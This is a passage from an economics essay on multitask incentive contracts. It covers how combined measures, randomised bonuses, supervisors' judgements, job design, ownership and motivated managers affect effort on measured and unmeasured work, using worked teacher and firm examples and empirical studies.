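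The angle formula can also be wrong when tasks interact. Budde (2006) points out that the principal needs the agent's efforts to line up with the ideal efforts. This is the same as lining up g with f only when the tasks' costs are separate and equal. In his example, only the first task has value, but doing some of the second makes the first easier, so the ideal mix is two units of effort on the first for each unit on the second. The measure (1, 1) induces equal effort on both. The plain formula gives its share of the possible gain as 50 per cent, but the true share is 75 per cent.

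### Choosing and combining measures

A measure should be judged by the actions that rewarding it will produce. Baker argued that it is a mistake to judge it, as people often do, by how well it tracks the thing they care about. Gibbons illustrates this with company accounts. A firm's earnings and share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated. Yet earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has no reason to invest for the long run. Past correlations reveal little about what a reward will do, because they come from how agents acted before it existed. Kaarbøe and Olsen describe Baker's explanation of why a school system may find standardised test scores informative and still not use them to pay teachers.

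With several measures, the principal can look for a combination that points in the right direction. The accounting scholars Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie solved this problem in 1994. Put the measures' sensitivities side by side as the columns of a matrix Y, and let Σ hold the variances and covariances of their errors. The agent chooses e = Ys when the rates are s, and the best rates are

s = (YᵀY + rΣ)⁻¹Yᵀf.

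Without risk costs, the formula gives the combination of measures whose direction is closest to f. In Budde's scorecard example, the measures are (2, 1) and (0, 1). A rate of one half on each gives (1, 1), which has the same direction as f and so recovers the last 10 per cent of the gain.

Risk makes the choice harder because faithful measures are often noisy. Suppose f = (1, 1) again. A test measures only the first task and has no error, while a record of pupils' long-term outcomes reflects both tasks equally but is so noisy that rσ² = 2. Either measure alone achieves half of the possible gain. The test rewards effort only on the first task. The record produces the right mix of effort but too little of it, because a strong incentive would be too risky. When both measures are used, Feltham and Xie's formula gives a rate of 2/3 on the test and 1/3 on the record. Effort is then 1 on the first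 task and 1/3 on the second, which achieves 67 per cent of the possible gain.

The district could restore the ideal one-to-one mix by ignoring the test, but it would fall back to 50 per cent. More generally, Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proves that a principal with enough suitable measures can induce the ideal mix of effort, but that doing so is efficient only if the same weights also make the combined measure as precise as possible. Thiele also shows that comparing measures by their signal-to-noise ratio, which works for a single task, is valid for several tasks only if the measures reward the same mix.

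A distorted measure can even outperform a faithful one with the same ratio. In Budde's example with interacting tasks, the faithful measure (1, 0) has an error variance of 1 and the distorted measure (1, 1) has a variance of 2. Because the two tasks help each other, the agent responds more readily to the distorted measure, so a given amount of work requires less risk. When r exceeds 2, the principal does better with the distorted measure.

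Managers have tried to combine measures through the balanced scorecard, a system that Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992. It sets financial results beside indicators such as customer satisfaction and staff learning. Budde calls a scorecard balanced if no change in effort can move one measure while leaving the principal's value and all the other measures unchanged. If no measure duplicates the others, a balanced scorecard gives a risk-neutral agent perfect incentives, but leaving any measure out of the contract brings distortion back. According to a study that Kaplan and Norton cite, companies that tied pay to scorecards had particular difficulty quantifying the softer customer and learning measures.

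### Keeping the agent guessing

An examiner who can set only ten questions may still get pupils to study the whole syllabus by keeping the questions secret. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed the same approach for the National Health Service in England, where hospitals had learned to exploit published lists of performance indicators.

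*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when an opaque incentive scheme is better than an announced one. In its model, an agent has two measurable tasks and finds one slightly easier. The principal wants both done but does not know which one the agent prefers. Effort costs (e₁ + λe₂)²/2 for an agent who prefers the first task and (λe₁ + e₂)²/2 for one who prefers the second, with λ at least 1.

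If both tasks earn the same announced rate, agents do only the one they find easier. To get both done, the principal would have to pay λ times as much for the task the agent dislikes. Offering a choice of contracts does not help, because agents choose the one that overpays the task they already prefer. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

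The opaque scheme pays a rate β for one task, chosen by a coin toss after the agent has done the work. An agent who puts everything into one task risks earning nothing from the bonus, so a risk-averse agent hedges by working on both. In the simplest version, the other task earns nothing and the two efforts differ by ln λ/(rβ). This gap narrows as risk aversion, r, or the reward rate, β, rises, and it widens as the agent's preference for one task, λ, grows stronger.

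For example, let λ = 1.2. With an announced rate of 1 on both tasks, the agent produces one unit of the preferred task and none of the other. A coin toss with β = 2.2 takes the same effort overall. If r = 1, the agent puts 0.50 into the preferred task and 0.42 into the other, and if r = 0.2, the efforts are 0.68 and 0.27. When r is below about 0.08, the agent stops hedging and does only the preferred task.

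The balance comes at a price. The agent now depends on one noisy measure at a high rate, and if the errors in the two measures are unrelated, bearing that noise costs about 2.4 times as much as under the announced scheme. The principal has to make up the difference. An announced scheme is therefore better if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to hedge, or if balance matters less to the principal than the preference does to the agent. Ederer and colleagues show that the best coin-toss scheme beats every announced linear scheme in three situations, provided the principal values balance enough:

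- The agent's preference between the tasks is slight.
- The agent is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.
- Spreading pay across both measures would hardly reduce the risk, because the errors are small or closely correlated.

A school district can use secrecy or randomness to balance teachers' effort between two tasks only if it can measure both. Keeping secret which parts of the mathematics syllabus will be on the exam can stop teachers from dropping the other parts, but it will not make them encourage curiosity if no exam could measure it. Randomness is more useful when a measure exists but is expensive. A district that can afford to observe only one lesson in fifty can still give teachers a reason to prepare all fifty by not letting them know which one it will observe.

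### A supervisor's judgement

Some work is hard to count, but a colleague can easily tell whether it is good. A head teacher who sits in on lessons can hear whether pupils ask questions. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer well known for its piece rates, based about half of its workers' pay on supervisors' assessments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. At Citicorp, part of a currency trader's bonus depended on how the bank's salespeople rated the execution of their clients' orders.

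A court cannot check such a judgement, so the employer could praise the work and keep the money. Gibbons sets out the condition under which the promise is believable. Let b be the promised bonus, V the employer's yearly profit from continuing the arrangement, and i the employer's yearly discount rate. If breaking the promise once would end the arrangement for good, the employer keeps it only when

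b ≤ V/i.

An employer who makes £2,000 a year from the relationship can credibly promise up to £20,000 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but only £4,000 at 50 per cent. If the relationship becomes less profitable, the employer can credibly promise less. Gibbons suggests this as one possible explanation for why IBM abandoned its pledge not to lay off staff after personal computers cut demand for its mainframes.

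A decent formal measure can undermine an employer's promise to pay a subjective bonus. An employer who breaks the promise can fall back on paying by the measure, and the better the measure, the less the employer loses. In Budde's scorecard example, the formal contract on (2, 1) achieves 0.9 of a possible gain of 1. A purely subjective bonus has to cover an effort cost of 1, but keeping the promise earns the employer only 0.1 a year more than the formal contract would, so the employer will keep it only if its discount rate is 10 per cent or less.

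The solution is to keep the formal contract and have the supervisor judge only what it misses. The bonus then has to cover only the additional effort cost of 0.1, so even an employer with a discount rate of 100 per cent would keep the promise to pay it. However, Budde assumes that the employer sees exactly what the agent contributed to each measure. Gibbons warns that results are worse when one party makes a judgement that the other can observe only imperfectly. Trials are needed to find out how fairly real supervisors judge.

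Judgements can also reward the wrong things. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, agents work to impress whoever decides on promotion, and some of the work that signals talent has little value. A firm may then do better to promote mechanically on verifiable results, even though it will sometimes promote the less able person.

### Goals without a measure, and new ways to game

Better measurement cannot help with a goal that affects nothing the principal or a supervisor can observe. Suppose three tasks are equally valuable, their costs are separate, and no measure responds to the third. Even with perfect measures of the other two, the principal gets at most two thirds of the possible gain.

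If tasks compete, measuring and rewarding a second task can further reduce effort on a third that remains unmeasured. Suppose a teacher by default puts one unit of effort each into arithmetic, spoken English and curiosity, with the same degree of competition between every pair of tasks as before. A unit of effort is worth 1 in each of the first two tasks and 2 in curiosity. If the district pays the full value of arithmetic alone, effort on curiosity falls from 1 to 0.5, and surplus is 0.75 lower than under a fixed wage. If the district also measures spoken English accurately and pays its full value, effort on curiosity falls to zero, and surplus is 1 lower than under a fixed wage.

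The district could avoid this outcome by setting both rates to zero, which is the best policy here. An extra measure never harms a principal who sets every rate correctly and can ignore the measure if necessary. But principals often can't ignore a measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a later pay rise or a better class. Once a score is public, the district no longer controls how much depends on it.

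Added measures also bring new opportunities for gaming. Suppose the principal values two tasks equally and has a perfect measure of the first, which achieves half of the possible gain. The principal then gains a measure of the second task, but a worthless activity raises it just as easily as real work does. The best rate on the new measure is one half, and the total rises to 75 per cent. If the worthless activity raises the measure three times as easily, the best rate is only 0.1 and the total rises only to 55 per cent. Paying a higher rate would reduce the total. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about managers. It argues that the best contracts put more weight on whatever is well measured, which leaves managers biased towards it, and that raising the reward for the poorly measured part would only increase gaming.

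The ranking of American law schools shows how this happens even when a scheme combines several measures. The magazine *U.S. News* used a published formula that gave 40 per cent of the weight to reputation, 25 to selectivity, 20 to graduates' employment and 15 to faculty resources. Ederer and colleagues report that schools found a different way to game most of these. Schools advertised their scholarship to influence reputation, cut the number of full-time students to raise the median entrance score, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Designers can calculate the angle between f and g only for activities they have thought of. Agents look for others, and every worthless activity they find that raises the score makes the true angle wider than the calculated one.

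## The case for dividing tasks and restricting activities

A school district that expects teachers to game every new measure can change their jobs instead of their pay. One teacher could cover the tested skills and another could lead discussions, so that a bonus for the first would not draw effort away from discussions. Similarly, a factory can pay machine operators by the piece without wearing out the machines if somebody else maintains them. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat job design, like pay, as a way to control effort. They also analyse who should own the equipment an agent uses and what else the agent may do during working hours.

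### Owning the equipment

Suppose a courier makes deliveries and also looks after the van. The takings are easy to count, but nobody can measure the care of the van, because the van's value is uncertain until someone buys it. Whoever owns the van gains or loses as its value changes. Like the home contractor, the courier will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it between the two tasks as asked, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total amount.

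Proposition 2 applies when both jobs matter enough that a fixed wage, with the work divided sensibly between them, produces more than the best the courier could do at either job alone. An employed courier should then get a fixed wage, because any commission on takings would lead the courier to stop caring for the van. A courier who owns the van would, without a commission, put all the work into the van and make no deliveries, so if independent contracting is the best arrangement, it includes a commission.

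For example, let t units of work on either job be worth 4√t, and let the courier's cost be (total − 2)²/2.

- An employee on a fixed wage puts one unit into each job, for a surplus of 8.
- An employee on commission makes only deliveries, and the surplus is at most 6.4.
- An owner who keeps all the takings puts 1.75 units into each job, for a surplus of 9.5 before the cost of risk.

The owner bears the risk in both the takings and the van's value. If that risk costs less than about 1.5, the courier should own the van and keep the takings. As the noise grows, a lower commission may keep ownership worthwhile at first, but employment eventually becomes better because its surplus does not depend on noise. Ownership therefore suits agents who tolerate risk, assets whose value is steady, and work that can be measured accurately.

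The economist Oliver Williamson had observed that incentives are generally strong between firms and weak within them. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this model as an explanation, and suggest that it also shows why a magazine might pay a freelance by the word and a staff reporter a salary. The employee's rate is exactly zero only because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes in the model. With a more general quadratic cost, the rate can be positive but is always lower than the contractor's.

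### Banning competing activities

An employer can forbid personal phone calls fairly easily, but would struggle to limit them to 2 per cent of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore consider an employer who can allow or ban a private activity but cannot ration it, whether the activity is making personal calls or selling another manufacturer's products.

An hour in the main job is worth p to the employer and earns the agent a commission of a. The agent works until one more hour would cost as much as it earns, and moves hours to the private activity until its last hour is also worth a. Total hours depend only on the commission, so every hour of private activity comes out of the main job. If the agent would spend t hours on an activity worth v(t), the employer should allow it only when

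v(t) > p·t.

The agent's private gain counts because the employer can offer a lower fixed sum to someone who is free to pursue it.

Suppose t hours of a private activity are worth 2√t to the agent, and the main job yields 1 per hour, of which the agent receives a share a. Another hour of the activity is worth 1/√t, so the agent stops when 1/√t = a, or t = 1/a². The agent gains 2/a from those hours, and the employer loses 1/a² in work. The gain exceeds the loss only if a is above 0.5.

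| Commission | Hours on the private activity | Value to the agent | Main work lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

At a commission of 1, the agent bears the full cost of each hour taken from the main job and so spends the right amount of time on private activities. At 0.25, the agent bears only a quarter of that cost and spends far too much time on them. In general, the higher the commission, the more private activities the employer should allow (Proposition 3).

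Proposition 3 also implies that the employer should sometimes allow a less valuable private activity and ban a more valuable one. Suppose a second activity is worth 0.2 an hour more than the first, however long the agent spends on it. At a commission of 0.55, the agent would spend 3.3 hours on the first, worth 3.6, so the employer should allow it. Because the second is more attractive per hour, the agent would spend too long on it, 8.2 hours worth only 7.3, so the employer should ban it.

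Proposition 4 connects the ban to the quality of the measure. The best commission is

a = p/(1 + rσ²/m),

where m is the number of hours of main work that one more unit of commission brings in. Allowing private activities raises m, because the agent can then bring hours back from them as well as working longer. Freedom and a strong commission therefore support each other.

The best commission and the agent's freedom can fall sharply together. In one example, the private activity is worth 2√t and the agent is content to work eight hours, with a cost of (total − 8)²/2. The employer does best to allow the activity and pay a commission of 0.64 when rσ² is 5, but to ban it and pay only 0.14 when rσ² is 6. Somewhat more noise in the measure thus changes the best arrangement from a fairly independent salesperson to a closely restricted employee on nearly fixed pay.

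Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," and employers need constraints most where measurement is poor. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy can be a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. The theory also predicts that employers will rely more on performance pay for people who work from home, where few rules can be enforced.

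A district could apply the same idea to teaching by forbidding practice tests for most of the year. That would leave teachers more time for discussion without anyone having to measure curiosity. But the district would have to know which activities compete with discussion and notice when teachers broke the rule. How well teachers used the extra time would still depend on their default effort.

### Sales forces and restaurants

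Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence on these propositions from two industries, but ran no tests of their own. Anderson's *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985) examined 159 American sales districts served by 13 makers of electronic components. In each district, a manufacturer could employ salespeople or use independent representatives. Manufacturers were more likely to employ their own salespeople where individual performance was hard to evaluate and where the district required a lot of work other than selling.

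Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the first finding in two ways. A sales force may build customer goodwill, an asset that nobody can measure. Noisy sales figures then favour employment (Proposition 2). Or a manufacturer with noisy sales figures may want to stop its salespeople from selling competitors' products, and may find this easier to enforce with employees.

The finding fits both explanations, as well as the one-task theory, in which a noisier measure calls for a weaker commission. Anderson interprets it as firms using surveillance instead of commission, and concludes that the data generally support transaction-cost theory, which holds that the difficulty of dealing with outsiders determines the boundaries of firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom emphasise that, apart from confidential information, transaction-cost variables such as specific training were not significant. Yet Anderson found that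 employed sales forces were more common for complex, hard-to-learn products, and selling such products seems to require specific training.

The result on nonselling work is better evidence for a multitask explanation. A representative on commission has little reason to promote a new product that will take years to sell, and the one-task theory does not include such work. But the study compared the arrangements firms had chosen, and did not measure goodwill or show that representatives neglected it.

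The restaurant evidence concerns chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their outlets and franchised the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have much stronger incentives than salaried managers because they own the outlet's long-term value, and without a strong reward for current sales they would focus too much on that value. A salaried manager, who doesn't own the long-term value, would neglect it if given the same reward.

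One of their sources, Krueger's *Ownership, Agency, and Wages* (1991), compared employees' pay at company-owned and franchised restaurants. Assistant and shift managers earned 9 per cent more at company-owned restaurants, and full-time crew 2 per cent more. Krueger studied pay because salaried managers have less incentive than franchisees to supervise their staff. The gap suggests that ownership affects how people run a restaurant, but it does not show whether a sales bonus would make managers neglect the long term.

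Later studies of franchising give the theory mixed support. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, surveyed them and found that firms franchise more when the franchisee's effort matters more, and own more outlets when the brand is more valuable. Both patterns also follow from a simpler model in which the franchisor and the franchisee each put effort into a single result, the outlet's sales. The franchisee's best share is

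βᵣ²/(βᵣ² + βₘ² + rσ²),

where βᵣ and βₘ measure how much the franchisee's and the franchisor's efforts add to sales. A valuable brand makes the franchisor's effort more important, so the franchisor should keep more of the proceeds. Nobody in this model neglects an unmeasured task.

The evidence on risk is harder to explain. Lafontaine and Slade report that chains franchise more where sales are more variable, although both this formula and Proposition 2 predict the opposite. They also report more franchising where outlets are widely scattered, and so presumably harder to supervise. The electronics firms, in contrast, turned to employees when performance was hard to evaluate. These last two findings may be compatible, because a restaurant chain can count a distant outlet's sales even if it cannot watch the manager, while the electronics firms had trouble telling who had made a sale.

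### Sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Either worker can do any task, and each worker's cost of effort depends only on their own total hours.

Under Proposition 5, the employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task. Suppose two workers each put five hours into each of two tasks. The employer must pay both workers the full rate on both tasks, or they will drop the one that pays less, so each worker's pay varies with the noise in two measures. If each worker instead spends ten hours on one task, the amount of work is the same but each worker's pay varies with the noise in only one measure, so the total cost of risk falls by half.

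Under Propositions 6 and 7, one worker should take the tasks that are hard to measure and the other those that are easy to measure. The second worker should also work longer and receive stronger incentives. "Hard to measure" here accounts for the time a task needs, because an hour-long task and a week-long task with equally noisy measures impose the same risk for very different amounts of work.

Suppose there are two workers and ten one-hour tasks, five with perfect measures and five with noisy ones. Working h hours costs a worker h²/2, neither worker does anything unpaid, and rσ² is 0.2 for each noisy task. To work h hours, a worker needs a rate of h on every task.

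| Division of the tasks | Effort cost | Risk cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours each, in any mix | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Four noisy tasks for one worker, the other six for the second | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Four and six hours, each with half noisy tasks | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The best division treats identical workers differently. If their hours are equal, both have the same rate, so it makes no difference who takes the noisy tasks. If their hours are slightly unequal, the total cost of effort hardly changes, but one worker has a lower rate. Most of the noisy tasks should go to that worker, because they impose less risk there.

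Separating easily measured tasks from hard-to-measure ones also reduces neglect. A teacher who covers only the tested skills can receive a strong bonus, because that teacher has no discussions to neglect. A colleague who leads only discussions can receive a fixed wage, without a bonus that would draw effort toward other work.

### Tasks that belong together

Some tasks cannot be separated in this way. A bricklayer's speed and care go into the same wall, so an employer cannot assign speed to one person and care to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade one for the other. They observe that firms that pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully too, which relies on measurement rather than job design.

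Other tasks can be separated but are better kept together. If arithmetic and discussion are complements, leading discussion takes less effort for a teacher who also teaches arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom rule out such complements by assuming that a worker's cost of effort depends only on total hours. They also assume that measurement errors are unrelated. If a flu outbreak would lower a class's scores in both reading and arithmetic, giving the subjects to different teachers spreads the risk, even though both are easy to measure. Narrow jobs also have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, lists lower job satisfaction, higher turnover and more absenteeism among the known problems of full specialisation.

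Holmstrom and Milgrom's comparison of jobs has a further difficulty. If an agent tires with total hours, adding a second person makes the work cheaper whatever the incentives are. In a review of multitask theory, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) argued that the usual assumption that tasks compete for an agent's effort is unsuitable for comparing different allocations of work.

In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) therefore assumes that working harder at one task does not make the other harder, and reaches a different conclusion. Suppose two employees serve two customers, each of whom needs both selling and aftercare. The firm can measure only its total sales to each customer, and selling raises that figure twice as much as aftercare does, although the two are equally valuable. If each employee looks after one customer, the same commission rate applies to both tasks,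 so the employee sells too much and provides too little aftercare. If one employee does all the selling and the other all the aftercare, with both earning a commission on both customers, the firm can pay the seller half the other's rate and get the right amount of each task.

Without risk, the second arrangement, which Corts calls a team, produces a surplus of 2, compared with 1.8 when each employee has a customer. But each team member bears the noise in two measures. If rσ² is 1 for each customer, the team produces 1.3 and the separate employees produce 1.5. The team is better only when rσ² is below about 0.3. In general, teams do better when the measures are badly distorted and rσ² is small.

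The conflict with Proposition 6 appears when sales to one customer are measured perfectly and sales to the other are not measured at all. Grouping tasks by measurability gives each employee one customer, so one employee has both unmeasured tasks. This yields 0.9, while the team yields 1, even though each team member has one measured and one unmeasured task. The example does not conflict with Proposition 5, because each task still belongs to one person and only the measures are shared.

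Corts traces the disagreement over grouping tasks to two assumptions. First, his employees do nothing without a reward, so an employer gains nothing by giving the unmeasured tasks to someone on a fixed wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that person does a useful amount of work on them. Second, Holmstrom and Milgrom give each measured task its own measure, so their specialist in measured work has no distortion left for a team to correct. Neither assumption suits every job. A bonus for teaching arithmetic is more likely to displace discussion than Corts's separate effort costs allow, but many real measures, such as a customer's total spending, combine several kinds of work.

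The case for separating tasks is stronger when they directly conflict. A bank may want an employee to sell loans and also to turn away bad borrowers, but success at the second reduces success at the first. Paying one person for both is difficult because effort on each task lowers the chance of earning the reward for the other. *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) reports that, when tasks conflicted, experimental subjects chose to make both efforts significantly less often if one person held both tasks than if two people held one each.

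The argument is weaker when the principal has only one overall measure for all the tasks. Balmaceda (2016), in *Optimal task assignments*, studies this case when the principal and agents are risk-neutral. The principal can get any combination of efforts from specialists, but only some combinations from one person doing every task. Those combinations cost less to obtain from one person, and the principal usually prefers to assign the tasks that way. The principal prefers specialists only when the tasks are complements and a successful result is worth fairly little.

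Even when tasks can be cleanly divided, the unmeasured job still has no reward. Once a district separates discussion from test preparation, the quality of discussion depends on how much effort the teacher leading it makes without a reward, which is a reason to give that job to a teacher who likes discussion.

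## The case for agents who care about the unmeasured work

Some teachers would lead good discussions under almost any pay scheme because they want children to leave school curious. A district that can hire such teachers may not need to measure curiosity, limit test preparation or give up its bonus, since they will do the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it.

### A teacher with a private motive

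The earlier quadratic example shows how much such a motive could achieve. Suppose the teacher in it, whose default effort is 1 on each task, acts as though each unit of work on curiosity were worth β to them. With u and v again as the departures from default effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, the teacher's conditions become

u + k·v = a and v + k·u = β,

which give v = (β − k·a)/(1 − k²). A motivated teacher does more unmeasured work to begin with, but a bonus displaces exactly as much of it as before. The difference is that the loss matters less. The last unit of work on curiosity is worth p₂ to the district and now costs the teacher β in effort, so giving it up loses p₂ − β instead of p₂. The best rate is therefore

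a = p₁ − k(p₂ − β).

The table uses the case in which a fixed wage was best, with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 2 and k = 0.5.

| β | Best rate | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus under a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.50 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.00 | 2.63 |

As β rises from 0 to 2, the best bonus rate rises from 0 to 1, which is the full value of measured work. The surplus reaches 5, the same as if the district could measure and pay for both tasks. Most of the gain comes from the teacher's motive, because a teacher with β = 2 produces a surplus of 4.63 even on a fixed wage. The bonus now serves to keep this teacher working on the tested skills, which they would otherwise stop teaching.

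Caring too much does harm. A teacher with β = 4 puts five units of effort into curiosity, far more than the results justify, and even with the best bonus, the surplus is no higher than with a teacher who doesn't care.

These figures leave the teacher's private value out of the surplus, which is appropriate if the teacher acts from duty and is no happier for it. A teacher who enjoys the discussions would accept a lower salary to lead them, so their enjoyment is a gain the two parties can share. Displacing a discussion then destroys that enjoyment as well as the pupils' benefit, and the best rate returns to p₁ − k·p₂, which is zero here however much the teacher cares. In this example, the case for combining a caring agent with a strong bonus therefore holds only if the agent acts from duty rather than enjoyment.

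### Why a principal might want a biased manager

In the table, the ideal teacher values curiosity as much as the district does. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue that a principal may do better with someone who values the worse-measured goal more than the principal does. The paper develops the argument of *Misaligned Agents*, and its result holds even when the surplus includes the manager's feelings.

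Their manager divides a budget between two goals, impact (such as environmental benefit) and profits. Let s be the share that goes to impact and m the share the manager would choose without bonuses. The firm pays b₁ for each unit of measured impact and b₂ for each unit of measured profit. Before deciding, the manager sees how much spending on each goal would raise its measure, ε₁ and ε₂, which average 1. The manager then chooses

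s = m + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c,

where c is how strongly the manager dislikes departing from m.

The bonuses are valuable because they make the manager act on information that the firm lacks, but they also shift impact's average share by (b₁ − b₂)/c. Because profits are better measured, the firm sets b₂ above b₁, and impact gets too small a share. Cutting the profit bonus would waste the manager's information about profits, and raising the impact bonus would encourage gaming. The firm can instead hire a manager with a higher m, whose preference for impact counteracts the profit bonus.

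When all the shocks have a variance of 1, the best manager's preferred share exceeds the firm's by

(ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + h),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between measured and true results for impact and profits, and h is the firm's cost of departing from its own preferred share. Suppose the firm wants to spend half its budget on impact, c = h = 1 and ρ₂ = 0.9. The first two rows of the table have a poor measure of impact, with ρ₁ = 0.3. The last two apply the same model to a firm with no measure of impact at all.

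| Measure of impact | Manager's preferred share | Rate on impact | Rate on profits | Average share for impact | Gain over always splitting equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 40% | 0.195 |
| Poor | 65% | 0.225 | 0.375 | 50% | 0.203 |
| None | 50% | none | 0.225 | 28% | 0.101 |
| None | 80% | none | 0.30 | 50% | 0.135 |

Choosing the ideal manager instead of an unbiased one raises the gain by a third when the firm has no measure of a goal, but by only about 4 per cent when it has a poor one. The argument therefore matters most for goals that a firm cannot measure at all.

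In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the agent chooses an effort for each task, and the principal, who knows that more of each is better, can give the tasks to different people. Chaigneau and colleagues' manager makes one decision about one budget, so the firm can't split the decision between people. The firm also doesn't know which allocation is right this year, because that depends on what the manager has seen. A bias could easily have made the decision worse, and if the firm could see everything and dictate the budget, any bias would only hurt the firm.

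A large enough bias is harmful. In the example with a poor measure, a manager who prefers 80 per cent for impact is no better than an unbiased one, and anyone more extreme is worse. In an earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, Chaigneau and colleagues also show that the best manager has no bias when both measures are perfect, when both are worthless, when both goals are equally well measured, or when the manager knows nothing useful that the firm doesn't.

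The supporting evidence is suggestive at best. Chaigneau and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals run by physicians had higher quality, and another in which the pay of non-profit hospital chiefs was increasingly associated with profits and size rather than quality. Both findings would fit a hospital that hired a chief who cared about patients and then paid for financial results, but they would also fit a hospital board that neglected quality when it set pay. A study of hospital contracts could test the model's more specific prediction that the gap between financial and quality incentives should be larger for physicians than for other chiefs.

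### Why the theories disagree about pay

In the teacher example and in Chaigneau and colleagues' model of a single firm, an agent who cares more about unmeasured work should get stronger incentive pay for measured work. Other economists have found the opposite, or no link.

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, studies officials whose pay doesn't depend on results. They work because they care what happens to the people they deal with, and Prendergast finds that the best official is usually biased for or against those people. According to the 2004 working-paper version, the direction of the bias depends on whether the client wants the official to get the case right. A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if it is needed, so a doctor who sympathises with patients takes more trouble over the diagnosis. A tax cheat benefits from a careless inspector, so the tax authority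 should hire inspectors who are rather hostile to taxpayers. Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials, because clients report only the mistakes that hurt them and so gain from sloppy work.

Prendergast added performance pay in a 2008 paper. As Chaigneau and colleagues describe it, the employer has a single overall measure and hires a different specialist for each task, and more biased agents get weaker incentives. The agents' own motivation replaces some of the pay. Chaigneau and colleagues find the same substitution for impact, the goal their manager favours, since the pay rate on impact falls as the manager's bias grows. In their model the rate on profits also rises, but only because the firm can measure and reward profits separately.

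Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, assume that the employer can't see who is motivated. The employer offers several contracts, each with its own bonus rate and fixed sum, and each worker chooses one. More motivated workers never choose a stronger bonus than less motivated ones, because they spend more of their effort on the unmeasured task, produce less measured output, and so gain less from a higher rate on it. In the teacher example, raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.17 to a teacher with β = 0 and 0.11 to one with β = 1. If the higher rate comes with a fixed sum that is 0.14 lower, only the first teacher will accept it.

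A single dominant employer makes the difference between workers' rates larger than it should be. It gives motivated workers the efficient rate and sets a higher one for the rest, so that motivated workers don't take the contract meant for the others. When employers compete for workers who differ only in motivation, everyone gets the efficient rate. With quadratic costs, the efficient rate is the same for every worker, because Bénabou and Tirole count the worker's own satisfaction in the surplus.

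A fair test of how managers' motives affect their bonuses would compare managers with different motives in the same firm or in firms with equally good measures. Other comparisons across firms can mislead because managers with different motives may go to different kinds of firms. In Chaigneau and colleagues' model, where many firms compete for managers, those who care most about impact go to the firms that measure it worst. Those firms use weaker bonuses for both profit and impact, because a strong profit bonus needs an impact bonus to balance it. If firms differ a lot in how well they measure impact, or don't much mind departing from their usual allocation, the managers who care most about impact get the weakest profit bonuses, even though each firm would give such a manager a stronger profit bonus than it would give a neutral one.

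### Whether pay erodes the motive

All these models treat the motive as fixed, whereas crowding out is the claim that paying people weakens their other reasons for working. It differs from displacement in the multitask model, where the teacher leads fewer discussions but cares about them just as much.

Crowding out would restore the case for weak incentives. If each unit of the bonus rate reduces β by one unit, a teacher who starts with β = 2 should get a rate of 0.5 instead of 1, and a teacher who starts with β = 1 should get no bonus.

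The psychologist Edward Deci ran the best-known early experiment in 1971. Twenty-four students worked on block puzzles in three sessions, and in the second session half earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During every session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzles or read magazines. Between the first and third sessions, the paid group's time on puzzles during these breaks fell from 248 seconds to 198, while the unpaid group's time rose from 214 to 242. With twelve people in each group, this was weak evidence, but many later experiments used the same design.

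In one of two influential studies published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid 160 students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. They also paid some of the students for each correct answer.

| Pay per correct answer (shekels) | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 34.1 |

A trivial payment did worse than none, but a larger one more than made up for any lost motivation.

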